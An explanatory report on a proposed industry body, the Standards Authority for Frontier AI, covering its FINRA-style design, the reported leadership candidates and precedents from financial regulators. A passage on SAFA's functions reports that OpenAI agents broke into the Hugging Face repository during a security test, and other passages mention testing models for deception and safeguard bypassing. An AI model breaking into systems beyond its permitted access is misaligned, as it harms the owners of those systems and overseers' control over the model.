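# The search for a leader of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA)

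## What SAFA is and how it came to need a leader

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the tentative name of a private body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in 2026. It would set common safety and security standards for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence, though people in the field disagree about which models qualify. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made the plan public on September 24. Unnamed people said the three companies would create the body "on their own, without government oversight" and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

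OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But the details of its name, timetable, planned functions and possible leaders all come from The Information's unnamed sources.

A working group was discussing candidates for SAFA's chief executive, chair and scientific adviser while the body's functions were still being designed. This account comes from the fullest summary of the September 24 report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, a writer for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, about the top post.

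### The FINRA model

A self-regulatory organization sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Every version of the AI plan draws on the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that covers American brokerage firms and is funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes.

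FINRA can do these things because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, "essentially farms out oversight to Finra", according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. The legal basis is the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended. With narrow exceptions, a firm that deals in securities with the public must join a registered association, which for brokers is FINRA. A brokerage therefore cannot respond to a fine by resigning its membership unless it also means to leave the business. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

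No comparable statute covers AI developers. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has expressly empowered to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and supervise them. Anyone who wants the same arrangement for AI must work through a securities regulator, persuade Congress to pass a new law, or go without legal backing. The plans made in 2026 initially relied on a securities regulator but ended up without legal backing.

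### From a public proposal to a private one

By early summer the AI companies had reasons of their own to want a fixed procedure. On June 2 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for voluntary federal oversight. The White House had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May after technology figures campaigned against it overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Also in June, the government put export controls on Anthropic, and the company temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported that both companies told officials these steps were out of proportion to the safety problems.

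On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modeled on FINRA and operate under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

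Under the procedure Hassabis described, the body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold, and any model above the threshold would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. The developer would then hand the model over for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. At first the body would draw up its tests in consultation with the laboratories; later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could tune a model to pass. Developers would share their models voluntarily at first, but once the protocol had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass to enter the US market. Hassabis also allowed for the body to coordinate a slowdown in development if matters became serious enough.

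In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis spoke of a timeline of "months" and hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a larger role for government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's "FINRA for AI" with Amodei's "FAA for AI", named after the Federal Aviation Administration, which would be a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release.

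Within days, a similar plan surfaced inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Trump had not yet looked at it. Bessent's plan named the overseer, which Hassabis had left open, but did not specify which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do with companies that were still privately held.

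Support looked broad in July. Kahn counted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the endorsers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and usually an opponent of technology regulation, saw merit in it. But by early September, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Sacks was mocking the FINRA approach on his podcast, saying it would leave models "lined up in a queue". He preferred a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films.

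Trump had meanwhile telephoned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the week of August 17, and accounts of the call differ. In The News International's version, which originated with a senior White House official, Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) gives a shorter account, in which he advised against the idea. Publicly, he argued that delaying a release by even a month would endanger the American lead over China, according to *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes the White House's* (2026), an item in the Shopifreaks newsletter. By then, officials were debating only how much self-regulation to have, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin,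 2026), which noted that both the FINRA option and the film-ratings option left the industry in charge.

The FINRA option reached the stage of a draft executive order, separate from the one Trump had signed in June. Two people who had seen the draft told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). It is less clear why the order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may well be true, since the two executives' opposition could have made officials less willing to support the order.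 The evidence that Huang opposed it is weaker than the evidence about Zuckerberg. In remarks on September 14 that The Straits Times quoted, Huang used the word "irresponsible" to attack predictions of catastrophe, and he did not mention a standards body.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved, according to 李's account of what unnamed people told The Information. No official has publicly confirmed this. If it is right, the three companies, which had asked for a federal overseer, went ahead without one because the government asked them to go first. That would also leave room for the government to step in later, so "without government oversight" might describe only SAFA's opening phase.

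The companies' talks became public in mid-September. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, they had started before September 12, when Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. CNN had reported the talks from its own sources by September 14, and OpenAI confirmed them a day later. The report that named SAFA came out on September 24.

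The September plan keeps the testing before release and the outside auditors from Hassabis's essay, but not the federal overseer. Without an overseer, the plan has no visible way to turn voluntary review into a legal condition of sale, which would have given the body its power under the July design.

### What it would do, and what was still open

Summaries of the September 24 report agree that SAFA would have four functions. It would support third-party testing, in which outsiders examine a model before release. It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. One recent incident occurred during a security test, when, as 李 recounts, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the code repository Hugging Face. SAFA would also turn laboratories' existing voluntary safety promises into specific standards of practice, a task to which 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*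 (2026) gives some emphasis. This is hard because two companies can make the same promise in the same words and do quite different things to keep it. Finally, SAFA would decide who is qualified to audit a model or a laboratory.

Nobody had decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The government already has an office that does this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By May, the leading models were going through its voluntary tests, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests on top of its work, 李 reports, but there was no agreement on how SAFA and CAISI would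 divide the work or avoid duplicating it. CAISI also lost its director in July, when Chris Fall resigned after about three months, according to Kahn, and the head of NIST became acting director.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on frontier safety and standards. 李 presents SAFA as better able to enforce its decisions and take a direct part in testing. Microsoft is not one of the three companies behind SAFA, although Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal.

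SAFA's membership was also unspecified. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so a body founded by three developers would set the threshold for their competitors' models. According to 李's summary, Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably stay outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold.

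Stan found no description of SAFA's powers. A Hong Kong summary, now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, describes the standards as voluntary. If so, SAFA could publish a finding, refuse to recognize an auditor or perhaps expel a member, but it could not keep a model off the market.

### Why the first appointment carries unusual weight

Unlike a new chief executive of FINRA, SAFA's first chief executive would start without a rulebook, a membership that cannot leave, or an agency above that can correct mistakes. That person would also have to deal with each open question in some form.

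Whether SAFA runs its own tests will depend heavily on what its chief executive understands and cares about. Running them would require recruiting scarce specialists and paying for a great deal of computing. Otherwise, SAFA would be a much smaller office that sets standards for other people's work. The chief executive also has to settle the boundary between SAFA and CAISI with Commerce Department officials, who have no obligation to SAFA, and persuade companies to join. Meta, for example, has no duty to join, and Meta's own chief executive has doubts about the whole approach.

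SAFA's lack of powers matters most. When a company defies FINRA, the penalty is backed by law. If a company defied SAFA, about the only consequence would be embarrassment, and how much would depend on whether customers, officials and the press believed the person who announced the defiance.

The three companies could, however, settle all four questions in a founding charter before anyone takes the job, leaving the appointee to carry out their decisions. Even then, a charter cannot foresee every borderline model or late incident report, and the first chief executive would have to rule on them with no precedents and no regulator to ask.

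People close to the dispute have already treated appointments as important. Zuckerberg's reported request to Trump in August was about who would sit on the body, not what it would be allowed to do. Kahn reports that the administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice for director of CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

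## What was reported about the search and how well it is established

The news about who might lead SAFA comes from a single article, published behind a paywall on September 24. According to Stan, Leo Schwartz and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported it, relying on people familiar with the matter. The article's free opening summary covers the three companies, the lack of government oversight and the hoped-for launch date, but no candidates. Most of the circulating information about the candidates therefore comes from outlets that summarized the article, and three of those summaries describe the search in ways that are easy to confuse.

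"People familiar with the matter" could mean members of the working group, company employees who heard about its discussions, government officials or friends of a candidate. Someone who favors a candidate can leak the name to make the choice look settled, and someone who opposes the candidate can leak it early to give critics time to object. There is no public sign that either happened here. The article did not rely entirely on SAFA's promoters. 李 cites at least one person who doubted the project, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organization, which may not solve the problem. That remark does not support the list of names, however.

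The Information also relied on unnamed people for its first article about the companies' talks, and OpenAI confirmed the talks within days. That makes it reasonable to believe that a working group exists and is discussing candidates, but it is weaker support for any particular name. Many people would know about talks among three large companies, but a shortlist can change from one meeting to the next, so even an accurate report of it may soon be out of date.

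The Information's topic tags for the article are visible outside the paywall and also give a little first-hand evidence about the names. They include Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar, Condoleezza Rice and Paul Christiano, which makes it unlikely that a summarizer introduced those four names by mistake. A tag shows only that the article discusses someone. Demis Hassabis has one too, though none of the summaries lists him as a candidate. David Friedberg and Beth Barnes have no tags, so the only evidence for them is 李's summary. The missing tags make the case for them only slightly weaker, since editors do not tag everyone an article mentions.

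### From considered to accepted

In a search for a chief executive, the two sides commit gradually. The people running the search have *considered* someone if they have discussed that person as a possible choice, perhaps without the person's knowledge. They have *contacted* someone if anyone acting for them has been in touch about the new body, even just to ask for advice. They have *approached* someone if they have raised a particular post and tried to find out whether the person would take it. An *offer* comes from whoever has the authority to fill the post, on terms the candidate can take or refuse, and the search has produced a leader only when someone has *accepted*.

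Journalists do not always keep to these distinctions, and often use "contacted" and "approached" to mean the same thing. But each stage supports different conclusions. If the working group considered Rice, at least one member probably thought her name worth discussing, but that is not evidence of what Rice thinks of SAFA. If the companies approached Krishnan, they were willing to risk a refusal, and presumably none of the three objected strongly enough to prevent the approach. It would not mean that Krishnan had agreed to anything.

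For the six people named, the summaries support the following:

| Person | Post discussed | Highest stage reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan, former AI adviser in the Trump White House | Chief executive, according to 金融界 | Approached, on the likelier reading of 金融界; otherwise contacted | Whether an offer followed |
| Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser | Unknown; perhaps chief executive or chair | Considered | Whether anyone contacted or approached her |
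| Condoleezza Rice, former US secretary of state | Unknown; perhaps chief executive or chair | Considered | Whether anyone contacted or approached her |
| David Friedberg, entrepreneur and venture investor | Unknown; perhaps chief executive or chair | Considered | Whether anyone contacted or approached him |
| Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit AI research group | Scientific adviser | Considered | Whether anyone contacted or approached her |
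| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board member and adviser to CAISI | Scientific adviser | Considered | Whether anyone contacted or approached him |

None of the three summaries mentions an offer or an acceptance. The table shows only how far each candidacy had gone by late September, so a candidate might already have declined, or the working group might have lost interest in them.

"Perhaps" appears in the table's second column because 李 does not match Krishnan, Prabhakar, Rice or Friedberg to a post. 李 lists the four together after mentioning the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, then separately names Barnes and Christiano as candidates for scientific adviser. This suggests that the first four were in the running for the other two posts, but not who was considered for which. Organizations often choose an eminent former official as chair, but that is not enough to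 conclude that Rice was a candidate for that post. The list of four ends with 等, which usually means "and others", so the working group may have discussed people whose names never reached the summaries.

### How the summaries differ

The strongest claim about any candidate comes from 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, which reported that the three companies had been in touch with Krishnan about the chief executive post. The verb it used, 接触, can mean either "contact" or "approach". The same article also uses it for several weeks of discussions between OpenAI and the other two laboratories, where "approach" would not fit. But "approached" is the better reading in Krishnan's case, because the companies most likely talked to him about the vacant post to learn whether he wanted it. They could also have asked him what the job should involve or who else might do it.

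The claim that Krishnan was contacted is uncertain. The 金融界 article carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data and that it is for reference only. Software or a hurried writer condensing a news story can easily change "considered" to "contacted". Krishnan's tag at The Information and his position at the top of 李's list make it very likely that he was a candidate, but neither shows that anyone had spoken to him. 金融界 also does not date the contact, which matters because it reports that Krishnan worked in the White House until June 2026.

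Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web four days after the original article, makes the more modest claim that members of the working group had "considered several well-known figures" for chief executive. Stan does not name them and says The Next Web had not independently verified the report. The claim would be true even if the group had contacted none of the candidates, and even if a single member had suggested each name and the rest had disliked them all.

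The word "several" means that Krishnan was not the only person considered for chief executive. The other candidates probably included one or more of Prabhakar, Rice and Friedberg, but they could also have been people whom no summary names.

The report that gives the names also includes the most important caution about them. The people familiar with the matter said that some of those on the list had not yet been formally contacted, and that it was unclear whether everyone on it was still under active consideration. Neither statement identifies the people it concerns. The first suggests that others had been formally contacted but does not establish it, and the word "formally" leaves open the possibility that anyone on the list had been contacted informally.

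All three accounts can be true. The working group could have drawn up a list of several possible chief executives, and the companies could have raised the post with Krishnan while postponing or dropping some of the others. This is probably the best reconstruction of what The Information's sources described, but it is still a reconstruction, and it depends on treating the three accounts as separate claims.

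The summaries report that the companies approached Krishnan and that the list of candidates includes Rice and Prabhakar, but none reports that the companies approached Rice or Prabhakar. If someone combines these reports and writes that the companies have approached all three, readers may ask why Rice is interested in leading an AI regulator, when she may have learned of the idea from the newspapers. The claim would also make SAFA look further along than it was. Three people considering an invitation would suggest that the search was close to its end, whereas a list that includes people nobody has contacted suggests that it was near its beginning.

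李's caution that candidates "had not been formally contacted" covers only some of the people on the list, and Krishnan may not be one of them. The caution is therefore not enough reason to dismiss 金融界's claim that the companies had spoken to Krishnan.

The two accounts also differ on who was acting. Stan refers to members of the working group, while 金融界 refers to the three companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The group acts for the companies, but a member can bring up a name in a meeting without committing any of them, whereas a message sent on behalf of all three would mean that they all at least wanted an answer. SAFA itself could not have contacted anyone because it did not yet exist. None of the summaries identifies the working group's members, so there is no way to tell whether a name came from one company or had the support of all three.

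The number of outlets that carried the story adds little to its credibility. Stan, 李 and 金融界 all rely on The Information for the account of the candidates, and none mentions speaking to a candidate or anyone in the working group. If Schwartz and Palazzolo's sources were wrong about Friedberg, every summary that included him would repeat the error. Reporting from a second newsroom with its own sources would be much better evidence. CNN provided this for the earlier story about the companies' talks, but that was ten days before the list of candidates appeared.

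### The search since September

OpenAI's public statements support the existence of the project but not the list of candidates. The September 15 statement reported by The Straits Times came nine days before the list became public, so it cannot confirm the list. According to 金融界, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had also confirmed that the talks with the other two laboratories had gone on for weeks, but he did not mention candidates either in the remarks it reported.

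A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmation or denial of the list, and no report of an appointment, a change of SAFA's name or a launch. The latest item found that mentions SAFA by name is Stan's, from September 28. The search did not include separate checks for later statements by Barnes, Christiano or the three companies, so it may have missed a comment from one of them.

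Organizations usually keep a search for a chief executive confidential until someone has accepted, and candidates with other jobs have good reason to want that. Ten weeks without news would be expected if the search were going well, but also if the companies had quietly given it up. The silence makes the earlier of the two hoped-for launch dates, in December, somewhat less likely, because SAFA would probably have begun to introduce its leader by now unless it planned to open under a temporary one.

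A White House event soon after the report may have changed the plan. On September 29, Trump hosted AI executives there and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centers on independent audits and internal controls. The commitments are voluntary. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

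The evidence does not show whether the accord gives SAFA a part, replaces it or leaves it as it was. If six companies promise independent audits, somebody has to decide who is competent to carry them out, which was one of SAFA's planned functions. But each company could also choose its own auditor, and then the accord would meet some of the demand for common standards without a new body or chief executive. Meta's signature does not show whether it would support SAFA, because a company can accept promises made at the White House and still refuse to join an organization that its competitors founded.

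On October 12 the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, mentioned a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). This is more likely to be CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, renamed to suit Trump's vocabulary, than SAFA, the private body, under a new name. The institute counts the center among the technical authorities it has worked with over three years of testing frontier models, and SAFA had not yet opened. The two could be confused because the center's name includes "standards" and the mention came less than three weeks after the SAFA report.

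## What the chief executive would have to do, and whom similar bodies chose first

No job description for SAFA's chief executive is public, and the working group may not have written one. But SAFA's four planned functions and the questions the group left open imply a fairly clear set of tasks.

### The tasks

The chief executive would need to hire people who can test AI models, or who can at least tell a good test from a bad one. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. A team of fifty would therefore cost about $50 million a year, before any spending on computing time. SAFA could hire fewer if it left the testing to others, but it would still decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory, and someone on staff would have to know the work well enough to turn an applicant down. Thomas would borrow experts from member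 companies for the committees that draft rules, and otherwise rely on full-time staff whose careers depend on SAFA. If the chief executive borrowed too many experts, engineers from companies such as Google would be drafting the rules for their own employers.

Some of the staff would also handle secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would bear on national security. Thomas considers security clearances essential for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests. Only the government can grant clearances, so SAFA would need its cooperation for some hires even if it operated without government oversight.

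The three companies would then have to agree on a first standard. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, their chief executives all want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. A usable standard must also specify what an auditor may see, for how long, and what counts as a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that can withstand deception. It also finds that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Each company will probably prefer the assurance level that least disrupts its release schedule.

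The chief executive would have no established method for settling such an argument. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that models outgrow benchmarks, that testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate describes a system on one date, though the developer may keep changing it. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which "critical" incidents companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). SAFA's rules for reporting AI incidents would raise the same problem, though three companies might agree on a definition faster than the federal government and whole industries could.

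Antitrust law complicates this, because competitors who jointly decide when each may release a product risk prosecution or lawsuits. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. As a quicker step, he suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would shield participants. The summaries of SAFA's plans mention neither measure.

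SAFA's leaders would also have to decide what counts as a frontier model. Thomas would start with any model whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. By his account, only a handful of the models on the market in July had crossed that threshold. He concedes that it measures the scale of training and not what a model can do, so a developer with efficient methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold. A threshold based on test scores, like the one Hassabis proposed, avoids that problem but requires someone to choose the tests and the passing score. Thomas gives control of the threshold to a government supervisor because existing members would want to set it to suit themselves, but SAFA would have no supervisor.

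李 reports that some people in the industry already fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues more broadly that companies that define safety on their own terms have no standards at all. SAFA's chief executive could best answer both complaints by adopting a rule that places a burden on the founding companies.

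The hardest task would be ruling against a company that funds SAFA. Suppose a founding company's model fails a test a week before release, and the company argues, perhaps correctly, that the test is faulty. In Thomas's design, the staff who investigate are separate from those who write the tests, and most disputes end in a settlement. A company that still objected could appeal to the body's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court. SAFA could copy the early stages, but the later ones require a law.

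The company could also stop paying. Nobody has reported how the founders would divide the costs, but if they paid equal shares, one departure would remove a third of the budget. Thomas proposes reducing that leverage with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would also require a law. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends using only money from outside the AI industry to fund the writing of safety specifications. It compares developers who pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. SAFA could accept outside money without anyone's permission, but the chief executive would have to raise it.

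Competition among the founders would help. Thomas expects developers to welcome scrutiny of their rivals, so two of the three might well support a finding against the third, though they would be less likely to do so if their own models were about to fail the same test.

In Washington, SAFA's leader would need to reach an understanding with CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that CAISI's staff and tools would limit how well such a check worked. SAFA's leader could cite this conclusion when offering CAISI help, but Commerce officials might not want help from a body funded by the companies being tested.

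Congress might act as well. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was backing a bill called FRONTIER. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill covers incident reporting and a standard for auditors to certify against, both of which are on SAFA's list of functions. The bill's strongest provisions apply only to catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage. The law could leave SAFA with little to do, or lawmakers could use SAFA's standards to fill in the details. The chief executive would have to make SAFA's case to Congress while one of SAFA's funders lobbied on the same bill.

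Finally, the leader would have to persuade other companies to join. Meta would gain a say in the rules by joining, and Thomas thinks developers who take part early would shape norms that last. He also suggests that the government buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards. That would be a much stronger inducement, but SAFA could not offer it. Support from abroad may be slow too. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that American allies will be reluctant to treat an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

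### Five criteria and how they conflict

These tasks suggest five criteria for judging a candidate.

| Criterion | What it means | Evidence that a person meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the funders | The person could rule against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic without losing money, a future job or close allies | No shares in the three companies and no recent pay from them; a past decision against someone able to retaliate |
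| Technical authority | Engineers trust the person's judgment of whether a test is sound, even when the result hurts their company | Respected work on testing AI, or experience running a technical staff whose findings outside experts accepted |
| Standing with both US parties | Republicans and Democrats would both work with the person and would not see the appointment as a favor to one side | Appointments by presidents of both parties, or public support from both |
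| Ability to bring in companies outside the founding three | Other developers expect the person to treat them fairly | An earlier agreement that the person persuaded competitors to join; support from Meta or open-source developers |
| Ability to build an organization | The person can hire scarce staff, raise money and have the body working within months | An organization that the person founded or greatly enlarged, and that went on working after they left |

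Past conduct is better evidence of a candidate's suitability than a title or a promise. Someone who sells their shares in Google has one less reason to favor the company, but may still hope to work there later. A famous scientist may be an authority in a field that has little to do with testing AI. Experience in government shows that one administration trusted a candidate, but it doesn't show that both parties would.

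Hardly anyone will do well on all five, because the experience that helps with one often counts against another. A recent White House adviser can reach officials and may know what the administration would accept, which would help with CAISI and the antitrust problem. But Democrats may regard the same person as the administration's representative, and SAFA would need their support if they won Congress or the presidency. Gadinis (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. A leader who seemed to be the White House's choice would make that distinction hard to maintain.

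Few people have both technical authority and independence, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. FINRA counts board members as independent only if they have no material business relationship with a member firm, and many of the people who understand frontier models best would fail a similar test. Ties to a laboratory can also be a political liability. Burns lost the CAISI job because he had worked for Anthropic, although that work was presumably part of his qualifications.

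Persuading other companies to join may require yet another kind of person. In August Zuckerberg reportedly wanted appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. A chief executive known for that approach might persuade Meta to join, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt that this person would ever rule against a developer.

The working group is also looking for a chair and a scientific adviser, so the chief executive does not need every strength. An adviser who knows how to test models could provide much of the technical authority, and a respected chair could deal with the party out of power. It is harder for them to make up for a chief executive who lacks independence, because the chief executive decides whether to publish or delay a damaging finding. A part-time chair also cannot hire and manage the staff. These are reasons to give independence and the ability to build an organization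 more weight than the other three in judging candidates.

Thomas would want board members with judgment, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight. He says this is closer to an activist investor, who buys shares in a company to force changes on its managers, than to an eminent academic. The description fits SAFA's chief executive at least as well, since the board would hear disputes that the chief executive had already started.

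### The first leaders of similar bodies

William Webster's appointment as the first chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) failed within three weeks, despite his strong record of public service. Congress created the board in July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Webster was a former federal judge who had directed the FBI and then the CIA, and presidents of both parties had appointed him to high office. The SEC appointed him on October 25 by three votes to two, with the Republican commissioners in favor and the Democrats against. The Democrats wanted John Biggs, the head of the pension fund TIAA-CREF and an advocate of stricter rules for auditors.

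Within days, the press reported that Webster had led the audit committee of U.S. Technologies, a company facing accusations of fraud. The committee had dismissed the company's outside auditors after they criticized its financial controls. Webster had told the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, about the company before the vote, but Pitt had not told the other commissioners. Pitt announced his resignation on November 5 and Webster announced his a week later.

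The episode is a warning for the three companies. Webster's record with both parties did not prevent a partisan fight, because the SEC chose him in a partisan way. The companies also need to make sure that what a candidate tells one of them reaches the other two. The PCAOB survived Webster's resignation because auditors of public companies had to register with it whoever was in charge, and William McDonough, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, became its chairman in 2003. By contrast, the three companies would have no legal obligation to continue with SAFA if its first leader resigned in similar circumstances.

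Mary Schapiro had a much easier start at FINRA in 2007, partly because she had much less to build. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed her to the SEC, and President Clinton had made her head of the agency that regulates futures trading. In 1996 she moved to the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and later became its chief executive. That association merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. The two organizations named Schapiro as chief executive in their merger plan, and the SEC approved the merger. She began with about 3,000 employees, a membership that could not leave and the power to fine or expel a firm.

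Schapiro left in January 2009 to lead the SEC under President Obama. Bernard Madoff's fraud had come to light a month earlier, and critics asked why FINRA, which examined the brokerage side of Madoff's business, had missed it. FINRA had no authority over the investment-advisory side, but a committee of its board later found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

Schapiro's experience supports looking for someone who has already run a regulator and worked with both parties. It does not show that such a person could persuade companies to accept unwelcome rulings voluntarily, because the brokerages had no choice. Madoff's case also shows that an experienced leader and legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that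 self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum resembles SAFA most in its founders and its lack of legal powers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, and about three months later they chose Chris Meserole as its first executive director. Meserole had directed the AI and emerging technology program at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists his responsibilities as advancing safety research, identifying good practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and others, and supporting the use of AI on social problems. The companies and several philanthropists also committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety research, enough to pay ten engineers for a year at Thomas's benchmark.

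Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This is encouraging for SAFA because it shows Meta will sometimes join a safety body that its competitors founded. But the Forum asked much less of its members than SAFA would. When it opened, Amodei described its role as coordinating best practices and sharing research, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Meserole's announced duties did not include judging members' models or announcing that a member had broken a rule. His time at the Forum is a good precedent for bringing rivals together, but it is little guide to how a leader would handle a dispute.

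Chris Fall's brief time at CAISI is harder to interpret. The office's first head was Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, who led it from early 2024, when it was the AI Safety Institute, until soon after Trump returned to office. Fall got the job after the administration dropped Burns. He is very probably the Chris Fall who directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. If so, he had run a large research program but was not known as a specialist in testing AI. CAISI reviewed models that developers submitted voluntarily, and it had no power of its own to punish developers.

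Fall left after about three months, at a delicate moment for federal technology policy, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, notes that nobody gave a reason. It could have been politics, the workload or something personal, so the resignation doesn't show that Fall was the wrong kind of person for the job. With turnover this quick, though, SAFA's chief executive could reach an understanding with CAISI's director and have to start again with someone else a few months later. CAISI carried on under the head of its parent agency, NIST, but SAFA would have no parent agency to supply a replacement.

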